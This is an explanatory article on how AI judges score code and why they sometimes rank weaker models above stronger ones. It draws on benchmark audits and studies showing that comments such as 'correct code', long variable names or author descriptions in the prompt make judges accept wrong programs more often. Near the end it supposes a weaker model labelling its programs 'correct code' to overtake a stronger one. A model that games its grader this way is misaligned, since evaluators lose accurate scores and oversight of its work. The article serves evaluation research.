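# When AI judges rank stronger models' code below weaker models' code

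## How AI judges and tests score code, and when a ranking reverses

Evaluators can score a language model's code by running it against tests or by asking a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade it. The judge usually reads the code without running it. Judges are useful where nobody has written tests or the old tests no longer run, and companies use their scores to compare models, route work and train new models. On tasks that also have tests, evaluators can check the judge's scores against the test results. The two usually agree about which model is better. In a ranking reversal, the judge gives the lower average score to the model that solves more tasks.

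### Tasks with hidden tests

Most test results in this field come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which draw their tasks from the history of real software projects. The model receives a project's code as it stood before a change, along with a written description of the bug or feature. It works inside a harness, the software that lets it read files and run tools, and submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards. The model never sees either set, and it solves the task only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, and 93 developers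 helped vet the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder benchmark of 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. It leaves out trivial edits, so the reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

A model's solve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch passes all the required tests. Here, "stronger" means only that a model has a higher solve rate than another on the same tasks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would not have merged many that passed the tests. The tests also have faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

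### How a judge scores a patch

The simplest method is point-wise judging, in which the judge sees one piece of code at a time and scores it, often from one to five. In pair-wise judging, the judge sees two pieces of code for the same task and picks the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming-contest problems, using pairs in which one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Point-wise judges often gave both programs the same score. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen family, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied them in the remaining 47%. Most of the other judges also tied about half the time.

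Pair-wise judging, which makes the judge choose between two programs, did better. But swapping the order of the programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14%. Across code generation, code repair and test writing, the best of the 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly about 82% of the time, while several older models stayed near chance, which is 50%. These accuracy figures are dated because the models are from 2025.

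A third method gives the judge a rubric, a weighted checklist written for one task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), one model first explores the project and writes the checklist, in which each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A judge then answers each item yes or no for a given patch, and the score is the weight of the items the patch meets divided by the total weight. If a rubric has items weighted 3, 2 and 1, a patch that meets all but the middle one scores 4/6, or about 0.67, even if it fails the tests.

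Human reviewers seem to need a rubric as much as models do. In *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, people assessing patches by hand agreed only weakly with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.307, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). A good shared rubric improved their agreement significantly.

### Two different mistakes

A ranking reversal occurs when a judge gives the stronger model a lower average score than the weaker one over a whole set of tasks. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark measures a different error, in which a judge prefers a wrong patch to a right one on a single task.

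A judge can prefer a failed patch to a passing one on a single task without ranking a weaker model above a stronger one, and vice versa. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubric judge is good at telling passing patches from failed ones. It scores a randomly chosen passing patch from their data above a randomly chosen failed one about 89% of the time. When it chose among 16 attempts at each task by the model Qwen3-32B, the chosen patch solved 40.6% of tasks, against 22.6% for a random choice. But all of those attempts came from the same model, so the result is little evidence of whether the judge would put two different models in the right order.

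### The condition for a reversal

Let p be a model's solve rate, a the judge's mean score on the model's passing patches, and b its mean score on the failed ones. A share p of the patches pass and the remaining 1 − p fail, so the model's expected average score is

S = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

This is equivalent to S = b + p·(a − b). The score changes linearly with p, from b for a model that solves nothing to a for a model that solves everything.

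Now take two models, A and B, with A the stronger. Suppose that the judge has the same a and the same b for both. Subtracting one score from the other gives

S(A) − S(B) = (pA − pB)·(a − b).

The first bracket is positive because A is stronger. If the judge scores passing patches above failed ones on average, the second is positive too, and A has the higher expected score. This holds even for a poor judge. With a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, the judge barely separates passing patches from failed ones, yet a model that solves 60% of tasks still has an expected lead of 0.01 over one that solves 50%.

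When a judge only answers yes or no, a patch scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Then a is the true-accept rate, the share of correct patches that the judge accepts, and b is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The false-reject rate is 1 − a. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same straight line for this setting and build on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an expected score of 48%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. Only a model that is right exactly 75% of the time gets an expected score equal to its true accuracy, but the expected scores still put models in the correct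 order.

So an imperfect judge reverses a ranking only if there is sampling noise, the judge does worse than chance, or its scores depend on who wrote the patch.

Sampling noise matters most when the models are close and the tasks are few. Suppose a yes/no judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 grades two models that solve 60% and 50% of tasks. Their expected scores are 0.74 and 0.70. On 100 tasks, the weaker model would score higher roughly one time in four, treating the two averages as independent. On 731 tasks, the size of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the chance falls to about 4%. Asking the judge about each patch several times does not replace adding more tasks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a majority vote helps on cases the judge usually gets right but hurts on cases it usually gets wrong.

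A judge is worse than chance for this purpose when b is larger than a. The line then slopes downward, and a better model earns a lower score. This is rare, but in Jiang and colleagues' point-wise test, the model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the higher score to the wrong program in 31% of pairs and to the right program in only 21%.

### When scores depend on the author

Author-dependent scores are the more troubling case, since they can reverse the order even when the judge is good and the tasks are many. The simplest version leaves passing patches alone and gives the weaker model's failed patches an extra d. The judge's mean on A's failed patches is bA, its mean on B's is bA + d, and passing patches from either model average a. The two expected scores are

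S(A) = pA·a + (1 − pA)·bA

S(B) = pB·a + (1 − pB)·(bA + d).

B overtakes A when S(B) is larger than S(A), and collecting terms gives the condition

d > (pA − pB)·(a − bA) / (1 − pB).

A small difference in how the judge scores failed patches can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 50%, passing patches from both average 0.90, and A's failed patches average 0.50. These scores are close to what Raghavendra and colleagues saw, where passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0 and failed ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. B then ranks above A if d, the amount by which B's failed patches outscore A's on average, exceeds 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.08.

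| Model | Solve rate | Mean on passing patches | Mean on failed patches | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.740 |
| B, no extra | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| B, extra of 0.05 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| B, extra of 0.10 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 |

The last row shows a reversal. Suppose also that every patch gets its group's mean score. Then the judge never scores a failed patch above a passing one on any task. It still puts the models in the wrong order, because it scores B's patches too high on the half of the tasks that B fails.

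The threshold also depends on the two models' solve rates. With the same judge and the same ten-point gap, B's failed patches would need an extra of 0.20 to reverse the ranking at solve rates of 90% and 80%, because few of B's patches fail and receive the extra. At 30% and 20%, they would need only 0.05. A judge can therefore get the order wrong more easily on hard benchmarks, where most patches fail. The ranking also reverses more easily when a judge scores passing and failed patches close together, because a − bA is smaller. The software-analytics company Faros reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that known-correct patches average only 0.80 with its rubric judge, so a model's failed patches in the high 0.70s would score almost as high as correct ones.

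Extra credit on B's passing patches can also reverse the order. B's total extra credit is the sum of the extra it gets on passing and failing patches, each weighted by that kind's share of B's output. The order reverses when this total exceeds (pA − pB)·(aA − bA), where aA is the judge's mean score on A's passing patches. In the example above, the threshold is 0.04.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the extra credit is deserved. If B's failed patches are nearly correct while A's are far from correct, a rubric judge should score B's higher. An author offset is the undeserved part of the difference, the amount by which a judge over- or under-scores one model's patches compared with equally good patches from other models. Two average scores are not enough to separate deserved credit from an author offset.

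Ameur and colleagues explain that hiding the author's name does not stop a judge from favoring one model, because the judge reacts to what it reads and different models write differently. For example, a judge might accept 20% of short wrong patches and 60% of long ones, whoever wrote them. If three quarters of A's failures are short and three quarters of B's are long, A's false-accept rate is 30% and B's is 50%. B gains 20 percentage points even though the judge treats both models' patches alike.

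Real judges' accuracy does vary this much with what they read. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that length may not be the cause. On code, Jiang and colleagues found that twelve judges averaged 79% pair-wise accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems in the two groups were not identical, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

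*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind outside coding. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. The value of a − b differed sharply between the two models' answers. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

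Fiedler's data also show why applying the same correction to both models doesn't fix a reversed ranking. One can measure a and b once and solve the formula for p, but if the same a and b are used for every model, with a above b, the corrected score rises in a straight line with the original score. The correction therefore widens the gaps between models without changing their order. In the biology case, it turned a false deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33. More generally, Ameur and colleagues state that corrected scores rank two models in the wrong order exactly when the error left in the weaker model's score exceeds the error left in the stronger model's by more than the true gap between them.

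### Four explanations

The best-measured case for code comes from Faros' *The effort halo*, an audit of failed patches. In that audit, a model that solved 16% of the tasks got a higher average score than one that solved 33%. There are four possible explanations for such results, and each changes a different part of the formula.

Judges may reward a familiar coding style, which would raise b for models that write that way. They may also mark down large patches, so a model that attempts more ambitious changes would lose points on both its passing and its failed work. A judge may also fail to understand a stronger model's code and reject correct solutions, which would lower a for that model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which did not study code in particular, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Finally, the tests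 may be at fault, in which case p is wrong and the judge's ranking may be right.

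## A measured case: a 16% solver scored above a 33% solver

In July 2026, Faros published an audit of the AI judge used in the model evaluations it sells. Its customers compare models on their own past work, where there is usually no way to check the judge's scores. For the audit, Faros ran the judge on public benchmarks, which have test results, and looked for errors in the same direction across many tasks.

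### Scoring only the failures

In Faros' rubric judge, one model writes a checklist for each task and another answers it. The judge sees only the task description, the patch and the checklist, and is not told which model wrote the patch. Faros' *The Model Is Not the System* (2026) groups the checklist items under four headings: scope of the file changes, match with the task description, integrity of the implementation and expected behavior when the code runs. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same four headings, so a fault in Faros' judge may also affect other rubric judges.

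Faros collected the patches that failed the tests, grouped them by the model that wrote them, and averaged the judge's scores in each group. Because all of these patches failed, a difference between the averages reflects either how close the patches came to working or an author offset.

The first round used 217 SWE-bench Pro tasks that ask for a new feature. Seven models attempted all of them.

| Model | Developer | Mean score of its failures |
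|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.81 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 | Google | 0.68 |

These are high scores for code that does not pass. Five of the seven averages match or exceed the 0.80 that this judge gives known-correct patches on SWE-bench Verified, although the tasks and rubrics differ.

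Some of the spread is legitimate, because stronger models' failed patches tend to be closer to correct. But one model that solved 16% of the tasks had a higher average score than another that solved 33%. If the scores on failures reflected only how close each patch was to correct, the 33% solver would probably be ahead.

To check whether the weaker model scored higher because it produced more near misses, Faros compared only the patches that passed none of their task's tests. The 16% solver had the highest average score in this group, 0.86, even though the 33% solver's failed patches looked closer to valid solutions when Faros reviewed them by hand.

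A patch that passes no tests may still be nearly correct, because a broken import can make every test fail on otherwise good code. Faros looked for such cases on SWE-bench Verified, where it had kept the full test logs. These cases made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures and came mostly from weaker systems. Removing them made little difference.

That check did not cover SWE-bench Pro, where the reversed pair appeared, and near misses may be more common there. In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Faros sorted 152 failed patches that had scored above the average passing patch. It classed 47% as near misses and 23% as working solutions with a different design from the official one. Faros drew these patches from all failures, including ones that passed some tests, so the percentages may not hold for patches that passed none. Near misses would explain the reversed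 pair only if the weaker model had produced more of them, but the manual review suggests it produced fewer.

Faros attributes the remaining difference to coding style, after experiments that edited comments, added logging and compared different harnesses around the same model.

### When the overall ranking would flip

In the audit, the 16% solver's failed patches scored higher on average than the 33% solver's. The audit did not report that the 16% solver also scored higher across all patches. Passing patches still scored well, and the stronger model has about twice as many, which raises its overall average.

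The formula from the previous section gives the size of the offset that would cancel this advantage. Call the 33% solver A and the 16% solver B, and suppose that passing patches from both average a. The overall order flips when B's failed patches outscore A's by more than

d = (0.33 − 0.16)·(a − bA) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.20·(a − bA).

So B needs an extra of only about a fifth of the gap between the average scores of A's passing and failed patches. As a first example, if passing patches average 0.90 and A's failed patches average 0.80, values near the middle of the table above, an extra of about 0.02 is enough.

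The gap between passing and failing patches could be wider. In an earlier validation on SWE-bench Verified, Faros scored 545 patches from 13 coding agents. Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.79, and those that failed averaged 0.54. With these means, B would need an extra of about 0.05.

| Means for A's passing and failed patches | A's overall score | B's overall score, no extra | Extra that B needs | B's overall score with an extra of 0.05 |
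|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 (assumed) | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.020 | 0.858 |
| 0.79 and 0.54 (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.623 | 0.580 | 0.051 | 0.622 |

With an extra 0.05, B is clearly ahead in the first row and just behind in the second. Both thresholds are small compared with the 0.19 gap between the highest and lowest averages in the audit.

The narrower gap is probably more accurate for SWE-bench Pro, where failed patches scored far above 0.54. The 152 high-scoring failures came from a set of only 509 patches, so about 30% of that set failed the tests and still scored above the average passing patch.

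Sampling noise can also affect the gaps between average scores. A model that solves 16% of 217 tasks leaves about 182 failed patches, and one that solves 33% leaves about 145. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 (an assumed figure), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.01, like those between the top three models in the table, but is less likely to produce a gap of 0.05.

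### A high correlation can hide a reversed pair

Before the audit, Faros had good reason to trust the judge. Using six models and about 500 patches from SWE-bench Pro, it had averaged the judge's scores for each model's failed patches and compared those averages with the models' solve rates. The Spearman rank correlation was +0.94, where +1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. According to the audit, this result still holds.

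A correlation of +0.94 sounds too high to allow a reversed pair. With six models, however, it implies one. Spearman's formula for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)),

where d is here the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbors trade places and everyone else stays put, each of the two has a rank difference of 1. The sum of squares is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.943. The next possible value below that is 0.886. So unless there were ties, a reported +0.94 means that exactly one pair of neighbors was in the wrong order.

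The correlation also doesn't reflect how far apart neighboring models' solve rates are. If no other model's solve rate lies between 16% and 33%, swapping those two models lowers the correlation no more than swapping models at 32% and 33%. The correlation can also stay high when a model is badly misplaced. If the judge's scores put the fourth-best of seven models first and keep the others in order, three of the 21 pairs are reversed, but the correlation is still 0.79.

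The +0.94 correlation is strong evidence that the judge tracks ability overall. Only six of the 720 ways to order six models agree this well with a given order, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But six models are too few to show how often the judge gets close pairs wrong.

Faros also checked whether passing patches outscored failed ones on the same task. It measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across the SWE-bench Verified projects it tested, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86. At 0.75, the failed patch scores higher in about one comparison in four.

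The 89% that Raghavendra and colleagues' judge reached is also an AUC, and a judge with a high AUC can still rank a weaker model above a stronger one. In the invented example earlier, every passing patch outscored every failed one, yet the weaker model ranked higher.

Repeating the judgment would not reveal such an error, because an author offset would recur in every run. When Faros ran the judge three times on the same patches, scores typically varied by about 0.02 and the runs correlated at about 0.96, but scores this stable can still be biased.

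### Replication on SWE-bench Verified

Faros repeated the audit on SWE-bench Verified, which has different projects and mostly smaller bug fixes. The patches came from 15 outside coding harnesses, including Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, paired with various models. Faros ran the benchmark's tests itself. Among zero-test patches, the highest and lowest averages were 0.35 apart, and differences between systems appeared in every project. These differences persisted when Faros changed the judge model and the scoring scale.

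The spread of 0.35 is not directly comparable with the 0.19 on SWE-bench Pro, because the gap between highest and lowest tends to grow with the number of systems, and there were 15 here instead of seven. A wide spread is also not itself a reversal, since the systems differ in ability. But in the two cases where Faros could compare the same model in different harnesses, the average score on failures still changed by about 0.2.

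A comparison of four current systems comes closer to the original finding. Their solve rates ran from 58% to 68%, and their averages on zero-test patches differed by 0.10. A system that solved 60% had the highest average, while one that solved 66% had the lowest.

With solve rates of 66% and 60%, the threshold for flipping the two systems' overall order is 0.15·(a − bA). That is 0.015 if passing and failed patches score 0.10 apart, and 0.0375 if they score 0.25 apart. The measured difference of 0.10 is larger than both, but it applies only to zero-test patches. If the two systems' other failures score the same and zero-test patches make up an equal share of each system's failures, the overall order flips when that share is above 15% in the first case, or above about 38% in the second.

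Close comparisons like this are common. *The Model Is Not the System* uses the same judge to rank combinations of models and harnesses on 211 tasks from Faros' own code, without running tests. In its June 2026 ranking, the harness Claude Code scored 4.71 points higher out of 100 with the open model GLM 5.2 than with Claude Opus 4.8. After the audit, Faros adopted a rule that treats gaps below about seven points as ties unless calibration supports a ranking, so that lead would not count. In a July ranking, the leader was 15.43 points ahead of the best closed model, well above the threshold.

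The audit covers only seven models, which form 21 pairs, and Faros singled out the reversed pair after seeing the results. The audit used a model to check code changes against a rubric without running them, and Faros has not tried judges that can run code or judges that work without a rubric. No peer-reviewed replication appears to exist.

### Independent comparisons of judges and tests

The closest independent study uses the same benchmark but a simpler judge. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, took 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all used the mini-SWE-agent harness, mostly with different models. Three judges read each patch and the bug report, then decided whether the patch fixed the problem. The study covered 250 tasks, and the submissions' solve rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

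Li measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The three judges scored between 0.71 and 0.79, so, ignoring ties, each reversed roughly 10% to 15% of the 595 possible pairs, or about 60 to 85.

Many of those reversals may be noise between models of nearly equal ability. Li also chose 20 pairs of related versions in advance, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and compared three judges' verdicts with the test results. In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the judge favored the version that did worse on the tests, but none of these reversals was statistically significant. Simulated judges whose errors did not depend on which model wrote the code reversed 21% of comparisons, close to the observed 18%.

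Some of the judges' errors did depend on which model wrote the patch, but these mostly favored the stronger models. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the submissions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. In the formula above, this makes d negative and widens the stronger model's lead. Li found the same tendency in eight submissions that used another harness, OpenHands. This tendency also fits Faros' +0.94 and suggests that the pair at 16% and 33% is an exception.

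An inflated lead can still mislead a buyer. In one of Li's pairs, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with higher reasoning effort had a solve rate 0.4 points lower than the old one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Yet two judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher, and both gains were statistically significant.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear reversal of overall averages in a different kind of coding test. It tested nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Each model filled in missing code at the cursor, and hidden checks then ran the result. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each completion out of 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

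| Model | Solve rate | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but scored three points below Mistral Medium 3.5, which solved far fewer. The scores are averages over both passing and failed completions, so this is the full ranking reversal that the Faros audit did not report.

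The judge was generous to Mistral's failures. By the formula, they must have averaged at least 8.8 to produce an overall score of 9.22, even if every passing completion earned a perfect 10. If GPT-5.5's failures had also averaged 8.8, its correct completions would have averaged only about 2.6. The judge must therefore have scored the two models' failures, successes or both very differently.

Unlike in Faros' case, Kumarappan and colleagues asked the judge to rate relevance and helpfulness, and they expected those ratings to diverge from test results. The DevBench reversal shows that a helpfulness score can be a poor stand-in for a solve rate, but it is weaker evidence about judges asked to assess correctness.

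The C# results also look wrong. Mistral solved 0.0% of those tasks, and its code had zero measured similarity to the reference answers, yet the judge gave it 9.26. A processing fault seems likely. But the reversal remains when C# is excluded. Averaged over the other five languages, GPT-5.5 solved about 45% of tasks and received a judge score of 6.10, while Mistral solved about 39% and received 9.21.

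The DevBench judge had also passed a reasonable validation. On 450 completions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average ratings of three human annotators. The two differed by more than two points in 50 cases, and the judge's score was the higher one in 31 of them. The most common reason was that the judge missed a subtle logical error in well-formed code because it could not run the code.

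Outside coding, Li found a statistically significant reversal on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, based on the final database state. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, but three other judges ranked the two models correctly.

Li traced part of the reversal to a rule in the agents' instructions against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check does not test for this, but GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

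## First explanation: judges reward a familiar coding style

The model that solved 16% of tasks received high scores on its failed patches. Faros attributes this to what it calls organic coding style, which is how a model organizes a solution, divides up the logic, chooses abstractions and fits new code into old. By this explanation, a judge scores a failed patch higher when it looks like the work of a thorough engineer. That raises b, the mean score on failed patches, for any model that writes this way. A related idea is that judges favor code that resembles what they would have written.

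Either preference would create an author offset, but the two would favor different models. If judges prefer code that looks careful, most of them should overrate the same models, whereas a preference for their own coding habits should make each judge overrate its own code and that of closely related models.

### The same model in different harnesses

The best evidence for a style effect comes from holding the model fixed and changing the harness. Faros could do this for two models, using publicly available patches for SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the mean score of each model's failures.

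| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tools | 0.62 | no data |
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Moving from SWE-agent to Agentless raised the average score by 0.21 for both models. Claude averaged only 0.07 more than GPT-4o within each harness, so GPT-4o's failures in Agentless outscored Claude's in SWE-agent. The harness effect is large for this judge, since passing patches averaged only 0.25 more than failed ones in Faros' earlier validation on the same benchmark.

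The model stays the same, so the difference in scores cannot come simply from which model wrote the code. But the failures may differ in quality, because a harness changes what a model can do. Agentless takes the model through set steps to locate the relevant code, draft many candidate patches and choose one with the help of tests. SWE-agent lets the model issue its own commands and decide when it has finished. Choosing among many candidates should remove some of the worst attempts, so the failures that remain may be closer to working, which would justify part of Agentless's higher score.

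Faros does not report how large that part is. It does not give each harness's solve rate, and its averages cover all failed patches, including ones that passed some tests. It would be cleaner to compare only failed patches from the two harnesses that were written for the same task and passed exactly the same tests.

Even if only a small part of the 0.21 were undeserved, it would matter, though. If four fifths were deserved, the remaining fifth, about 0.04, would be roughly enough to reverse the overall order of the 66% and 60% solvers in the previous section, assuming passing and failed patches score 0.25 apart.

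### Comments and the argument by elimination

Faros first suspected comments, because the models its judge overrated also wrote more comment lines. Across models, overrating correlated with comment lines (+0.50), error handling (+0.54) and logging or print statements (+0.71). It correlated less with the number of files touched (+0.36) and with helper functions (+0.32).

These figures are weak evidence. Each model supplies one data point, and Faros does not state how many models it used. If it used the seven in its main audit, a correlation would need to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around +0.71 would run from about −0.09 to 0.95. Faros also reports five characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would correlate highly by chance.

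The experiments are more informative. Faros made copies of failed patches that differed only in their comments, and checked that the executable code was identical.

| Change to the comments | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Add neutral comments or repeat the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Add professional comments claiming the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Remove the model's own comments | −0.006 |

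None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and all are much smaller than the 0.19 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models in the audit. Comments therefore seem to appear alongside the favored style without causing the higher scores.

Logging and error handling did no better at raising scores. When Faros added both to failed Python patches, the average score fell by 0.05. Both are also rare in real failed patches, with logging in about 3% and error handling in about 10%. Even if error handling added 0.30 to the score of every patch containing it, a model that used it in 10% of its patches would see its average rise by only 0.03.

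After ruling out these features, Faros concludes that the remaining explanation is the code's overall structure and idiom, though it describes this as an inference. The inference depends on having considered all the plausible explanations, and Faros omits at least two.

Some failures may be closer to working in ways the tests don't register. The checklist may also introduce a preference, because the model that writes it may describe the solution it would have written itself. A patch that solves the problem differently would then miss items even if the judge had no preference about style. Faros changed the judge model and the scoring scale, but neither change would remove a preference built into the checklists, and it does not list the model that writes the checklists among the components it varied.

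A direct test would be to rewrite one failed patch in another system's style without changing its behavior, then score both versions. Faros has not reported such a test.

### Edits that leave the program unchanged

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether superficial changes to a program affect an AI judge's verdict. The researchers collected human solutions to beginner programming-contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they used one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 problems, giving 2,000 programs in total. They removed the existing comments and then applied one of six changes that do not affect what a program does. A judge read the problem and the program and decided whether the program was correct.

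For Python, the judges accepted these shares of the programs:

| Change | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
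| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges more likely to accept a program, whether or not it was correct. The effect was even larger for Llama 3.1 70B, whose acceptance rate rose from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct Python programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for wrong programs.

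Shifts of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose that GPT-4o judges two models that solve 60% and 50% of a set of Python tasks, and that the rates in the table apply to their code. If both models submit plain code, the judge accepts 65.6% of the stronger model's programs. If only the weaker model labels its programs "correct code", the judge accepts 70.6% of them. If the weaker model uses random variable names instead, the judge accepts 66.0%, which still puts it very slightly ahead.

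Real models do not differ in such crude ways, so these figures are better evidence of what can mislead a judge than of how often it happens. The judges also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Within this group, however, larger models were not reliably more resistant. For example, misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

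Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding gave some protection. In a trial with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, it cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1. But the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from about 72% to 67%.

The result for "correct code" seems to contradict Faros, whose persuasive comments had almost no effect. The most likely reason is that Moon and colleagues asked for a single verdict, which a confident claim can sway. Faros' judge answers specific questions about the patch, and a claim of overall correctness doesn't answer any of them. The judge models and the code also differ, and a comment may stand out more in a short program that has no others. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

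Removing comments from programs made the judges in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark slightly less accurate, but it left Faros' scores almost unchanged. Both results can hold because the experiments measured different things. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a judge picks the correct program from a pair, which depends on how far apart it rates correct and wrong code. Faros edited only failed patches, so it measured b alone. If comments help a judge recognize correct code, removing them lowers a and leaves b unchanged. Changes in the scores of individual patches could also have canceled out in Faros' average.

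Neither finding suggests that comments explain much of the 16% and 33% case. Moon and colleagues' work does strengthen the broader claim that features that don't affect how code functions can change a judge's verdict. It fits less well with the idea that judges like *familiar* code, since judges more often accepted programs with variable names of 24 random letters, which few programmers or models would use. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of a single random letter lowered acceptance, while names of two or more letters raised it. The researchers suggest that judges may take longer names as a sign of sophistication.

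### Notes about who wrote the code

A judge can also respond to information in the prompt about the code's author. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added one of eleven short descriptions of the two candidates to the prompt without changing the code. A twelfth condition swapped the candidates' order. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model as judges on 5,352 pairs published by Jiang and colleagues, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

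Each note gave contrasting descriptions of the programs in first and second position. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy in choosing between two programs for the same problem.

| Description of the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
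| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, this small judge picked the first program more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The share of its verdicts that matched across two runs on the same pairs also rose, from 58.6% without a note to 86.1% with this one, so an evaluator who checked only for consistency would have taken the biased judge for the better one.

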